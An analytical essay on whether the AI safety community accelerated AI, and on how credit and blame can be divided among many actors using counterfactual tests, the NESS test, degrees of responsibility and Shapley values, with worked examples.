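# Attributing AI Acceleration and AI Risk Reduction among Many Actors

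## What is being credited or blamed, and on whom?

The safety community is the loose group of people and organisations whose stated aim is to reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and the donors who fund them. Some of its members later founded, funded and staffed OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the "frontier labs", as people in the field call the companies that build the most capable general AI models. Chipmakers, investors, universities and governments also advanced AI, and people disagree about how much of the speed-up, or of whatever safety there is, is due to the safety community.

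Shane Legg could be credited with reducing AI risk and blamed for accelerating AI. Before he co-founded DeepMind, he gave talks warning about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. By 2018 he had set up two teams at the company, one to make AGI safe and one to build it. Some staff nicknamed the second the "danger team". This account comes from Richard Ngo's *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026). Ngo worked on safety at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, and he now thinks that his field went badly wrong.

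Ngo argues in full in *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment* (2026) that people who meant to make AI safe became one of the main forces making it more powerful. Critics outside the field had made a similar charge earlier: Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) accused those who warn of extinction of doing their best to hasten it. Many people inside the field disagree. One commenter under Ngo's post argued that Google Brain, Facebook's AI lab, Nvidia and scattered academics would have continued anyway, only more slowly, and that the heads of the resulting labs would never have mentioned extinction. In *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, Schmied (2026) put the chance that safety work has done more good than harm so far at perhaps 60 percent, but said he was very unsure of the number.

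### Basic terms

Writers define AGI differently. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) gives OpenAI's definition as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work. Ngo prefers to define it as AI that can generalise about as well as humans do. A system could meet one definition years before the other, so a date for AGI means little until its author says which definition they are using.

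Timelines are estimates of when AGI, or something like it, will arrive. Acceleration means bringing a given level of AI capability forward in time. Suppose a lab reaches some level in June 2026, and would have reached it in June 2027 without a certain research paper. Then the paper accelerated AI by twelve months at that level. It may have brought later levels forward by much less if, for example, a chip shortage was going to delay everyone anyway. A forecaster who moves an estimate for AGI from 2047 to 2035 has shortened their timelines without necessarily accelerating anything, although people often say "shortening timelines" when they mean acceleration.

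Capabilities research is work to make AI able to do more, and alignment research is work to make it do what people intend. But one project can be both. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they preferred. Safety-minded researchers developed the method for language models as a step towards supervising more powerful systems, but it also makes a chatbot more pleasant to use and so easier to sell.

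Ngo concludes that the distinction has lost most of its meaning. In the discussion below his post, he offers a rough replacement that sorts work by its distance from the hard parts of the alignment problem. The first kind of work addresses those parts directly, the second is meant to make the direct work possible, and the third is meant to support the second. He puts RLHF in the second category and building ever larger language models in the third, and he thinks the justifications get shakier with each step. Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic on supervising AI systems that are hard for people to check, wrote the most detailed reply. He also thinks the line between alignment and capabilities is not a natural one, but he draws nearly the opposite lesson, that researchers who shy away from capabilities questions do worse science. Since the two disagree about so much else, their agreement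 on this point is some reason to treat the word "alignment" in a paper's title as weak evidence of how the paper affected the pace of AI.

### Where the safety community ends

A definition based on stated aims has the major advantage that outsiders can check it. They can read what a founder signed, without having to guess at motives they can't inspect.

The AI safety community also includes people with opposite aims. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns against building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), describes two camps. One believes that superintelligence is coming whatever anyone does, so their own company or country had better build it first. The other believes that nobody should race to build it. Members of both say they belong to the AI safety community. Ngo divides the field more finely, into clusters that include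 one campaigning for a pause, one around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, an early research group) and one in academic machine learning. Bergal (2026), expressing a view shared by many at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, also counts those who bring in newcomers, such as career advisers, event organizers and university groups, in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*. Such projects seem to work. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, when Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred people in the field, over 60 percent named a specific project of this kind as one of the most important factors in their choice of path. If one of those recruits later takes a job making models more powerful, it isn't obvious who should be credited or blamed for that work.

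Three sorts of people test the boundary.

It is unclear whether a lab founder who cites AI risk counts as part of the AI safety movement. Sam Altman's first email to Elon Musk about what became OpenAI, which Ngo quotes, said that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* likewise traces OpenAI to the writings of people who feared AI. But one reader of Ngo's account thought that Altman saw a chance to advance himself and took it, and that the talk of risk was incidental. Public statements don't settle the question either, because lab leaders have signed one about AI risk but not another. Tegmark points out that Altman, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. He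 offered a 2025 statement against racing to superintelligence to the heads of all the US frontier labs, and none of them signed.

An engineer who builds products at a lab with a reputation for safety is even harder to classify. Such a person might have joined Anthropic out of fear of AI and now spend the day making its model, Claude, better at writing code. This engineer belongs to the safety community by belief, but probably not by job. The engineer may answer that a careful lab needs revenue to stay at the frontier, so product work is indirectly safety work, which reopens the dispute about the word "alignment". Counting by job gives a few hundred people, while counting by belief could give many more. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) estimated that the people working on AI safety might all fit on one transatlantic flight, and compared spending on such roles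 to a rounding error. Marks, however, says that Anthropic has many capabilities staff who care about safety. Even the published headcounts depend on judgement. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) guessed what fraction of each organisation's staff worked on safety, and a reader objected that the total was probably much too low.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, which is mostly a stake in the lab, and some of that money will probably pay for safety research. But the same shares gain value when AI advances quickly. Attribution is harder still when the person is only an investor. Ngo lists a $400 million investment by the fund Situational Awareness, aimed at a bottleneck in chip production, among the things that "AI safety people" have done to speed AI up. A commenter who had worked at OpenAI replied that he didn't think of the fund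 as safety people. Another reader pointed out that its research director, Carl Shulman, used to work at MIRI. A third complained that the fund's founder, Leopold Aschenbrenner, openly wants the United States to race, so nobody can accuse him of betraying a wish to slow down. Ngo answered that Aschenbrenner had served on OpenAI's alignment team and was near the centre of the field's social network. That answer judges membership by career history and friendships rather than stated aims, and so attributes the $400 million investment to the safety community.

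None of these cases has a correct answer, but a narrow definition of the community can be kept separate from a broad one. The narrow definition covers people whose main work is reducing catastrophic risk and the donors who pay for that work. The broad one adds founders, staff and investors who give AI risk as a reason for what they do. Under the broad definition, the community ran much of frontier AI research and so almost certainly accelerated AI a great deal. Under the narrow one, it supplied arguments, some research and some introductions, and arguing that it accelerated AI requires showing each step by which these contributions did so. The broad definition increases the possible credit as well as the blame, because it includes the labs' safety teams along with their product teams. Under some formal rules for dividing credit, the community's share also depends on whether it counts as one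 actor or many.

### The other actors

Chipmakers, especially Nvidia, supplied the processors that labs use to train and run their models. Large technology companies such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta supplied data centres, research groups and existing customers. Investors supplied more capital than any charity could. Academic researchers developed much of the basic method of neural networks and taught many of the people the labs later hired. Governments gave research grants, made the rules on visas and chip exports, and more recently set up institutes that test AI models.

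According to figures Ngo cites, AI investment accounted for 39 percent of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, and the capital spending of just five technology companies exceeded the whole world's investment in oil and gas production. The safety community looks tiny by comparison, but AI spending on this scale is recent. A small group can matter more when hardly anyone else is paying attention, and Ngo argues that this was the case for much of the last decade, when people reasoned as though they were making a tiny addition to a large effort that was in fact still small.

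The categories also overlap. Google is a technology company that owns a frontier lab and designs chips. The US government sets visa rules, but safety advocates in Washington have worked to make it easier for AI researchers to enter the country.

### Cause, blame and what to do next

People who argue about this history tend to mix up three questions. Did the safety community cause AI to come sooner, or to be safer? Is anyone in it morally responsible for that? And what should someone worried about AI do now?

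Answering the causal question requires comparing the world as it is with one in which the actor did something else. Marks concedes that many pieces of alignment research made AI more commercially valuable and so drew in investment, but he wants the benefits counted too before he accepts that the research made things worse. He says that today's models could do a great deal of damage but mostly don't, and that they do much of their reasoning in text people can read. Ngo replied that nobody can reliably work out such comparisons. This reply also weakens his own claim that the field "pessimised" its aims, meaning that it brought about the opposite of what it set out to do, because that claim depends on the same kind of comparison. Other commenters pointed out that "pessimised" leaves the baseline unstated. It could mean that safety advocates left alignment worse off than if they had never existed,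 or only worse off than if they had all refused to do capabilities work. One commenter thought the first implausible and the second quite likely.

Moral responsibility depends on what people knew, what they intended and what alternatives they had. Ngo argues that if two groups are each trying to do something bad, both are responsible for it even if removing either one would not have prevented it. That seems right. If two people push a car off a cliff, neither is excused because the other would have done it alone. But Ngo uses the principle to criticize a charitable funder's support for OpenAI, and much of the disagreement is about whether that support was a bad thing to attempt.

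Hindsight complicates blame because blame depends partly on whether a decision was reasonable when it was made. During the discussion, a reader told Ngo that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder and a critic of the labs, had once praised an early OpenAI paper on RLHF, mainly for measuring where the method fails. Ngo said this moved him a little towards thinking that the work was a reasonable bet that turned out badly. That affects how much blame the work deserves, but it doesn't change RLHF's effect on the pace of AI.

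The answers to the two questions can even be different people. Ngo holds alignment researchers to a higher standard than other AI researchers because he thinks they consider their effects on the world more earnestly, whereas he sees nearly all capabilities researchers as following local incentives. One can accept that and still believe that a chipmaker with no views on AI risk did far more to speed AI up. There is also some doubt about what it means to blame a community. One reader remarked that AI safety has no boss, and another asked whether the phrase "alignment community" makes it tempting to treat a loose group as though it could make decisions. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power?*, a response to Ngo, takes his accusation to cover only "a significant part" of it. Individuals and organisations made the choices, and blame is easier to defend when it names them.

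Marks considers what the past implies for his own career. He follows much the same policy as the researchers who developed RLHF, so if they made things worse, he should change it. He accepts that the policies are similar and says the conclusion depends on whether those researchers did make things worse. The inference is reasonable, but it assumes that the present resembles the past, and in one respect it doesn't. So much outside money is now in AI that one more safety researcher who lets slip a useful idea probably changes the date of AGI by less than the same person would have in 2018. Someone could therefore believe that the safety community did real harm and still join it now. A kinder view of the past doesn't commit anyone to repeating it, either. Marks defends much of the record, but he still thinks that speeding up a favourite lab is very unlikely to be the best way for someone to improve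 the world. He would rather see people with that goal work at independent evaluators, at government testing institutes or on the labs' safety teams.

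## Did an actor make a difference if others would have done the same?

The usual way to measure what an actor contributed is to compare what happened with what would have happened without that actor:

Counterfactual impact of A = (outcome with A) − (outcome without A)

Courts use a yes-or-no version, the "but-for" test, under which A caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without A. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* opens with the philosopher William MacAskill's case for applying the same comparison to good deeds: "What matters is not who does good but whether good is done". The formula works well for one actor at a time, but the answers for several actors do not necessarily add up to their combined effect.

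Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz invented calculus at roughly the same time. Sempere (2019) points out in *Shapley values* that if either man had never lived, the other would still have invented it, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero. Their impacts therefore add up to zero, even though the two men did invent calculus.

Jointly funded projects have the opposite problem, because the same impact is counted more than once. Suppose a research project costs $2 million and only two donors will fund it, each giving $1 million. If either donor drops out, the project doesn't happen, so each gets credit for all of it. If the project brings some AI capability forward by a year, the donors' separate impacts add up to two years.

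Derek Parfit, a British moral philosopher, accepted the double counting. In one of the cases in his *Reasons and Persons* (1984), four people must stand on a platform to save a hundred trapped miners, and the rescue fails if any of them stays away. Parfit says that each of the four saves a hundred lives, with the help of the others. Dividing the total among them leads to worse choices. If each rescuer counted as saving only 25 people, a rescuer who could save fifty others alone would leave, and fifty more people would die overall. Dividing also goes wrong when there are too many rescuers. If five people turn up when four are enough, each one's share is twenty lives, so a rescuer who could save ten people elsewhere would stay. Those ten would die, even though the miners would have survived without the fifth rescuer.

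So the counterfactual figure is the right one for someone deciding what to do when everyone else's choices are settled, but it isn't a share of the total. Each donor can truthfully say that the project would have failed without them, but the two donors together did not speed AI up by two years. People who want shares need another rule, such as the Shapley value, which averages an actor's added value over every order in which the actors could join.

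### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when several causes act and each would have been enough to produce it. Preemption is when one cause produces the effect before a backup cause can. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, a survey of the idea in law and philosophy, illustrate both with fires. In a case of overdetermination, two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. In a case of preemption, the first fire destroys the house before the second arrives. Under the but-for test, neither fire counts as a cause in either case, because the house would have burned down without it.

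The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes two assassins who take aim at a dictator. One fires, and the other sees this and holds back. The dictator would have died even without her shot, but she obviously killed him. The philosopher David Lewis tried to rescue the counterfactual approach by tracing the chain of events. Once the bullet is in the air, the other assassin has already held back, so the death depends on the bullet, and the bullet depends on the woman who fired it. No such chain runs from the other assassin to the death. Lewis's method doesn't help when two bullets strike together, and he set those cases aside because he thought people had no clear judgements about them. Wright and Puppe reply that almost everyone clearly judges both bullets to be causes.

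When two labs publish the same method in the same month, anyone can read both papers. But if one lab publishes and its rival then abandons a half-finished version, the rival may leave no public trace, and a historian has to guess how close it was.

Parfit keeps the counterfactual test for single acts but adds a claim about sets of acts. Suppose X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him, so neither makes a difference given the other. Parfit says that both shooters still act wrongly, because an act that harms nobody by itself can belong to a set of acts that together do harm. He defines the responsible group as the smallest one for which the harm would not have happened if all its members had acted differently. The word "smallest" excludes bystanders, because the victim would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently.

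Parfit's claim supports Ngo's view of joint responsibility. But it is a moral claim and gives no way to calculate how many months of acceleration to assign to X. It also needs amending when more people join than are needed. If five people stand on a platform that needs four, any two could have stopped the rescue by staying away, so there is no single smallest group. Parfit then appeals to what people had reason to believe, and says that someone who believes enough others have already joined has no moral reason to join them.

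### A necessary element of a sufficient set

Judges can't set awkward cases aside as Lewis did, and legal scholars worked out a test that handles them. H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré published the central idea in 1959. In *Causation in Tort Law*, Wright (1985) revised it and named it the NESS test, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition counts as a cause if it belonged to some set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the result but would not have been enough without it.

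Under this test, the first of the merged fires is a cause. Even leaving out the second fire, the first fire, the house, the oxygen, the dry fuel and the wind are together enough to destroy the house, and without the first fire the remaining conditions are not. The second fire is a cause for the same reason. A fire that arrives after the house has burned down fails the test, because any sufficient set containing that fire would also have to include a house still standing when it arrived.

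The test also covers contributions that were neither necessary nor sufficient on their own. If three people vote for a motion that needs two votes, each vote is a cause because it forms a sufficient pair with either of the others.

Wright and Puppe disagree about lopsided cases. Suppose a motion needs 200 votes, and one shareholder casts 200 for it while another casts 100. Wright counts the smaller shareholder as a cause, because those 100 votes plus "at least 100" from the larger shareholder make a sufficient set. Puppe doesn't, because the larger shareholder's votes were enough alone. The same question arises when a charity gives a little money to something a technology company was already funding in full. On Wright's view the charity contributed, though he adds that courts generally excuse a contributor whose part was trivial by comparison.

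Wright also separates causing a harm from making somebody worse off. The law often limits liability when the injury would almost certainly have happened anyway, from a cause nobody was legally responsible for. People who say that AI would have advanced at the same pace without the safety community may be making a claim about whether it made anyone worse off. They can accept that safety advocates helped cause what happened and still deny that the advocates changed the result.

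### Degree of responsibility

NESS gives only a yes or a no. *Responsibility and Blame*, by the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, proposes a degree of responsibility instead. An actor's degree is 1/(k+1), where k is the fewest other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that actor. An actor who isn't a cause gets zero. If a candidate wins by eleven votes to nil, five voters would have to switch before any remaining vote was decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the candidate wins by six to five, every winning vote is already decisive, so each winning voter's degree is 1.

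Suppose five donors each give $1 million to a project that needs $3 million. The project would still be funded without any one of them, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero. But if two donors withdrew, the project would need all three of the others. So k is 2 and each donor's degree of responsibility is 1/3. Leaving dates aside for now, the rules compare as follows.

| Case | Counterfactual impact | NESS cause? | Degree of responsibility |
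|---|---|---|---|
| Two inventors, either enough | None for either | Both | 1/2 each |
| Two donors, both essential | All of it for each | Both | 1 each |
| Five donors, any three enough | None for any | All five | 1/3 each |
| One lab acts first, a rival stands ready | None for either | First lab only | 1/2 for the first lab, 0 for the rival |

Degrees of responsibility aren't shares either, since the five donors' degrees add up to 5/3. Chockler (2016) says in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that the measure matches the way people allocate responsibility, at least qualitatively. But it can miss differences that most people would care about. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) criticizes the measure for using only the smallest group an actor belongs to and ignoring how many such groups there are. Suppose a project needs $2 million,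 one large donor gives $2 million, and two small donors give $1 million each. All three get a degree of 1/2, even though the large donor could have stopped the project together with either small donor, while the two small donors could not have stopped it without the large one.

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately from responsibility, as the degree of responsibility an actor should have expected given what the actor knew. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle holds live bullets, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. Chockler and Halpern warn that neither number measures moral responsibility.

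The measure also ignores time, which is a worse defect when judging effects on the pace of AI. A lab gets 1/2 whether its rival is one week or ten years behind.

### When a replacement would have come later

In technology, "someone else would have done it" nearly always means that someone else would have done it later. An invention can have several would-be inventors, but they seldom finish on the same day. So the useful form of the counterfactual test compares dates:

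Acceleration due to A = (date without A) − (date with A)

Parfit does something similar in passing. In one of his cases, X gives a man a slow and painful poison, and Y kills him painlessly before it takes effect. Parfit notes that Y's act shortens the man's life by a few minutes, and weighs that loss against the pain it spares him.

Wright and Puppe object to this sort of move in court, because a lawyer can make almost anything look necessary by describing the injury in enough detail, for instance as the destruction of the house at 3:04 by two fires. They argue that the time is usually not part of the legal injury, so adding it to the description is a trick. That seems right for house fires, but people who ask whether an actor accelerated AI are asking about the date, so it belongs in the description.

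Suppose Lab A reaches some capability in January, Lab B would have reached it that July without any help from A, and Lab C would have taken two years longer than B. Removing only A delays the capability by six months, and removing only B changes nothing, but removing both delays it by thirty months. If A and B both belong to the safety community, the community sped up the capability by thirty months, even though the two labs' separate effects add up to only six. A community can therefore be hard to replace even when each of its members is easy to replace.

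The six-month estimate is also right only if B would have moved at the same speed without A. The true delay is longer if B's investors put up money only because they saw A succeed, and shorter if B would have hired A's best researchers. Similar reasoning applies to individuals. A lab that loses a candidate usually hires the next one on its list, so the effect of the first candidate taking the job is the difference between what the two would do in it, plus whatever the second does instead.

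Nobody knows in advance whether the backup will work. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism* imagines three teams working on a vaccine, each with an independent 50 percent chance of success. A team makes the difference only if it succeeds and the other two fail, which has a 12.5 percent chance of happening. The three chances add up to 37.5 percent, although the chance that at least one team succeeds is 87.5 percent. The post concludes that teams reasoning this way would undervalue their work, and that sometimes none of them would start. A commenter made the stronger argument that 12.5 percent is right for a team that knows the others will go ahead. If the others are still deciding, the figure is wrong because it assumes they will go ahead, and the teams should talk to each other.

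### Thresholds and marginal effects

Estimates of this kind usually start from small changes, such as one more grant or one more researcher. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, argue that such reasoning often fails. They criticize charity evaluators in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources it has, for using what the last dollar achieved to predict what the next one will achieve. They call this "myopic marginalism".

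In their example, a farmer wants to clear her field of rocks that each take two people to lift. The first worker can't lift any alone. If the farmer assumed that a second worker would achieve as little as the first, she would never hire anyone, and the field would not be cleared. Social change can work the same way. Footbinding in China lasted a thousand years and ended within a generation once a large enough minority gave it up. Persuading the family that tipped the balance achieved nearly everything, although persuading the first families had achieved little or even hurt them.

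A donor could make this mistake about AI. If the last grant to a lab had no visible effect on the pace of research, the donor might infer that the next would be equally harmless, but the next one might let the lab open or convince large investors. Ngo makes a complaint related to this objection, that people in the field treated their work as a tiny addition to a large effort.

The best reply comes from Parfit's discussion of voting. He uses an estimate that one vote in a close state has about a one in a hundred million chance of deciding a US presidential election. The result affected two hundred million Americans at the time, so the expected benefit of a vote is twice the average benefit per American, which could easily exceed the trouble of voting. The same arithmetic works for any threshold. If a project needs some unknown number of grants between 1 and 100, with each number equally likely,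 each grant has a 1 percent chance of being the one that tips it. Its expected effect is a hundredth of the total, the same as the average. Marginal reasoning still works, provided that it uses expected effects and doesn't assume that the next contribution will have the same effect as the last.

Côté and Steuwer reply that nobody knows where the tipping point is, and that past cases are too few and too different to supply the odds. They accept that the Shapley value would handle thresholds in principle, but calculating it requires the same missing information. Their objection shows that the evidence for expected effects can be weak, but it isn't a reason to give up on them. They also grant that the problem is manageable when the fixed costs are known, as with a water treatment plant. Historians of AI sometimes have this kind of information, because the records of a lab's founding may show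 how much money it needed, who offered it and whether anyone else was willing to pay.

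## Can a Shapley value divide credit and blame?

A claim that the safety community caused, say, a fifth of AI's acceleration makes sense only under a rule whose shares add up to the whole. The best-known such rule is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. It comes from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of what groups can achieve together. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes it as a player's expected worth to a coalition that forms at random.

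Imagine that the actors arrive one at a time in a random order, and that each gets credit for whatever the total rises by on its arrival. An actor's Shapley value is its average credit over all the possible orders:

Shapley value of i = Σ [ |T|! × (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T with i) − v(T) ]

Here n is the number of actors, T is any group that leaves out i, |T| is the size of T, and v(T) is what T would achieve by itself. The sum runs over every such group, including the empty one. The first bracket is the fraction of arrival orders in which exactly the members of T come before i. The second bracket is the counterfactual impact of adding i to T, whereas the usual counterfactual test compares the whole world with and without i.

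Only one rule meets all four of these conditions:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to what everyone achieves together.
- Symmetry: two actors who would add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
- Linearity: an actor's share in two projects taken together is the sum of its shares in each.
- Null player: an actor who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.

Parfit, who accepted double counting, would reject efficiency, but anyone who wants to divide a total has to accept it.

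### Capital and two groups of researchers

This invented example has three actors: capital (C), a group of researchers motivated by safety (S), and a group of researchers who are not (O). Capital with either group brings some AI capability forward by 24 months, and capital with both brings it forward by 27. Capital without researchers achieves nothing, as do researchers without capital. The three actors can arrive in six orders.

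| Order of arrival | C adds | S adds | O adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, S, O | 0 | 24 | 3 |
| C, O, S | 0 | 3 | 24 |
| S, C, O | 24 | 0 | 3 |
| O, C, S | 24 | 3 | 0 |
| S, O, C | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| O, S, C | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 17 | 5 | 5 |

The counterfactual impacts are 27 months for capital and 3 for each group of researchers. These add up to 33 months, but there are only 27 to divide. The safety researchers can truthfully say both that the capability would have come three months later without them and that their Shapley share of the speed-up is five months. But the capability would not have come five months later in any possible history. If both groups of researchers had been absent, the entire 27-month speed-up would have been lost, although their shares add up to only ten months.

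Most of the five months attributed to the safety researchers comes from the one order in which capital arrives first and they arrive second. It may seem odd to count that order at all if the other researchers already had plenty of capital when the safety researchers arrived.

### Sempere's case for Shapley values

Sempere thinks the real order should not count, because people could manipulate it. In one of his examples, Alice waits until Bob has donated to a project that needs them both, then pays her half and claims the whole result.

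His example closest to AI concerns GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI. Ten people each make a copy freely available, and the first copy released causes all the harm, which he puts at 10 million units. Each person's counterfactual impact is zero, because the other nine would have done it anyway. The ten are interchangeable, so each has a Shapley value of minus 1 million.

An equal split is a better answer than zero if the ten acted independently at about the same time, but it is much harder to defend if one person released a copy and the other nine followed a month later. Sempere's follow-up, *Shapley Values II* (2020), distinguishes cases like these in its discussion of Parfit's miners. Five rescuers who notice the danger together get a fifth of the credit each, but a fifth rescuer who joins only after seeing four others on the platform gets nothing. The formula gives the latecomer nothing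 only if whoever sets up the problem specifies that the latecomer would never have gone without the other four.

*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) uses Shapley values to divide blame. In one example, a hundred fishermen share a lake, and the fish will die out if ten or more of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so they all do, and each can correctly say that he made almost no difference. Friedenberg and Halpern first work out how much blame the group deserves, which depends on how hard it would have been for the fishermen to coordinate, and then divide that amount. If the fishermen could easily have agreed on a limit, the group deserves a lot of blame and each of them gets a hundredth of it. If no two of them speak the same language, there is hardly any blame to divide. If AI labs say they are racing only because their rivals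 are, their blame under this method would depend on whether an agreement to slow down was ever feasible.

Sempere also imagines a job in which someone can produce 100 units of good, with seven qualified applicants who would otherwise be idle. He gives the organisation 85.71 units and each applicant 2.38, but those are the figures for six applicants. With n applicants, the organisation adds 100 units unless it arrives first, so its share is n/(n+1). Sempere guessed (n−1)/n, which doesn't match his own figures for fewer applicants. For seven applicants, the organisation gets 87.5 units and each applicant about 1.79. These figures match Shapley's table for a market with one left glove and seven right gloves.

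Six of the seven applicants never do the job, but they get as much credit as the one who does. Likewise, a lab that could have built some AI system but didn't would get the same share as the equally capable lab that built it. This equal split may be an acceptable measure of how replaceable the builder was, but it seems wrong as a measure of blame, because it blames people for harm they could have caused but didn't.

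### Who counts as one actor

Now suppose the outcome is all or nothing, so that capital and any one research group are enough to produce it and further groups add nothing. With one rival group, the safety researchers make the difference in one of the six orders in which the three can join (capital, then safety researchers, then the rival), so they get 1/6 of the credit. With two rival groups, they make the difference in two of the 24 orders and get 1/12.

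The safety researchers' share halves even if the two rival groups are just the old one counted as two. The rivals still have 1/6 between them, and the missing twelfth goes to capital. Dividing capital into separate actors can raise or lower the safety researchers' share.

| How the actors are counted | Capital | Safety researchers | Other researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three actors | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
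| Other researchers as two groups | 3/4 | 1/12 | 1/6 in all |
| Capital as chipmakers and investors, both essential | 5/6 in all | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| Capital as two investors, either one enough | 1/2 in all | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Sempere encountered this problem in his own example, in which an Indian state vaccinates 3 million people alone and 3.5 million when a charity sends out reminders. The charity's Shapley value is 250,000 vaccinations if the government is a single actor, and about 45,000 if it is ten separate bodies that are all essential. He points out that the charity still spends far less per vaccination than the government, $2.20 compared with about $17, so some conclusions hold even when the grouping changes.

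An essential actor can increase its total Shapley share by splitting into several essential actors. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) considers payments to people who supply data for training AI. Two suppliers who are both essential get half each, but if one of them registers as two suppliers, each with an essential part of the data, that person collects two thirds. The paper proves that no payment scheme can both pay exact Shapley shares to the registered names and prevent people from gaining in this way.

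When essential actors merge, their combined share falls. According to *False name manipulations in weighted voting games* (2009), if n players are all essential and k of them merge, the merged player gets 1/(n − k + 1). So if ten organisations were all essential to some advance in AI, and five of them belonged to the safety community, the community's share would be 1/2 with the organisations counted separately and 1/6 with the community counted as one. Merging can increase the combined share of actors who can replace each other. If the two research groups in the all-or-nothing example merged, their combined share would rise from a third to a half.

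A related rule, the Banzhaf value, avoids part of the problem. It averages what an actor would add to each possible group of the others, giving every group equal weight. When two actors merge, their combined value is the sum of their separate values. But *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) notes that among rules of this type, only the Banzhaf value has that property, and only the Shapley value always adds up to the total. In the example with months, the Banzhaf values are 18.75 for capital and 6.75 for each research group, which add up to 32.25 months.

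Grouping matters less when every actor is small. Shapley models farmers who pool their land and labour, and finds that if each is already small compared with the whole, splitting them into even smaller farmers hardly changes the values. This might apply to thousands of academic researchers, but not to Nvidia or Google. For an outcome with a few large actors, a single percentage is close to meaningless without the list of actors used to calculate it, and reporting the share under several lists would be more honest. Comparing percentages from different lists is also risky. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* says that its Shapley-based measure is meant for comparing players within one model, not for comparisons between models.

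### Estimating what each group would have achieved

Once the list of actors is settled, someone still has to estimate what every possible group of them would have achieved. Three actors can form seven groups, ten can form 1,023, and twenty can form more than a million. Only the group that includes every actor has a result we can observe.

In the example with months, most of what people argue about is the safety researchers' counterfactual impact, which can be calculated from the figure of 24 months for capital with the other researchers (27 − 24 = 3). Their Shapley value also requires a figure for capital with only the safety researchers. Suppose that combination would have managed only 6 months. The safety researchers' counterfactual impact is still 3 months, but their Shapley value drops from 5 to 2, while the other researchers' value rises to 11. So the safety researchers' share can more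 than halve because of a guess about a world with no AI researchers outside the safety community, and nobody has much idea what that world would look like.

Shapley values have worked better where an equation could fill in the missing figures. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted an equation to about 230 models to predict performance from a model's size, training data and date. It then used Shapley values to split the improvement between larger scale and better algorithms. Better algorithms got about 19 percent of the credit for the improvement from a 2012 neural network to OpenAI's GPT-3. Their share fell to 11 percent when the starting point was a 2016 network and to 7 percent when it was a 2018 one. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) did the same for image recognition and gave algorithms 25 to 71 percent, depending on which two systems it compared.

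Even these figures may separate contributions that depend on each other. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that two innovations, both of which help more as computing power grows, could account for most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023. If an idea helps only on very large computers, its benefits are a joint product of the researchers and the chipmakers, and a two-player Shapley value splits a joint product equally. All of this work also divides credit among inputs rather than people, and there is no equation for what OpenAI would have done without a particular donor.

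The follow-up, *Shapley Values II*, proposes calculating the shares under many assumptions and averaging them by probability. This is easy to calculate because Shapley values are linear, so the average of the shares equals the share calculated from the average figures. Someone who thought 24 months and 6 months equally likely in the last example would give the safety researchers 3.5 months. The probabilities would still be guesses, as they are in any estimate of counterfactual impact, but a Shapley value needs more of them.

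### Using shares to decide, praise or punish

In his 2019 post, Sempere also proposed that altruists choose projects by Shapley value. Suppose Alice and Bob each have $1,000. Project P costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of good, while projects Q and R cost $1,000 each and produce 10 units each. If each expects the other to fund P, each can have a counterfactual impact of 15 by funding P but only 10 by funding Q or R, so both fund P and produce 15 units in total. If they choose by Shapley value, P is worth only 7.5 to each of them, so they fund Q and R and produce 20.

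*Shapley Values II* quotes a comment in which the philosopher Toby Ord asked what happens if Bob has already paid for his half of P. Alice can now complete P for 15 units or fund Q for 10, and a simple use of Shapley values would lead her to fund Q, which is worse. Ord suggested counting people as players only while their decisions are still open, and treating everyone else's choices as fixed.

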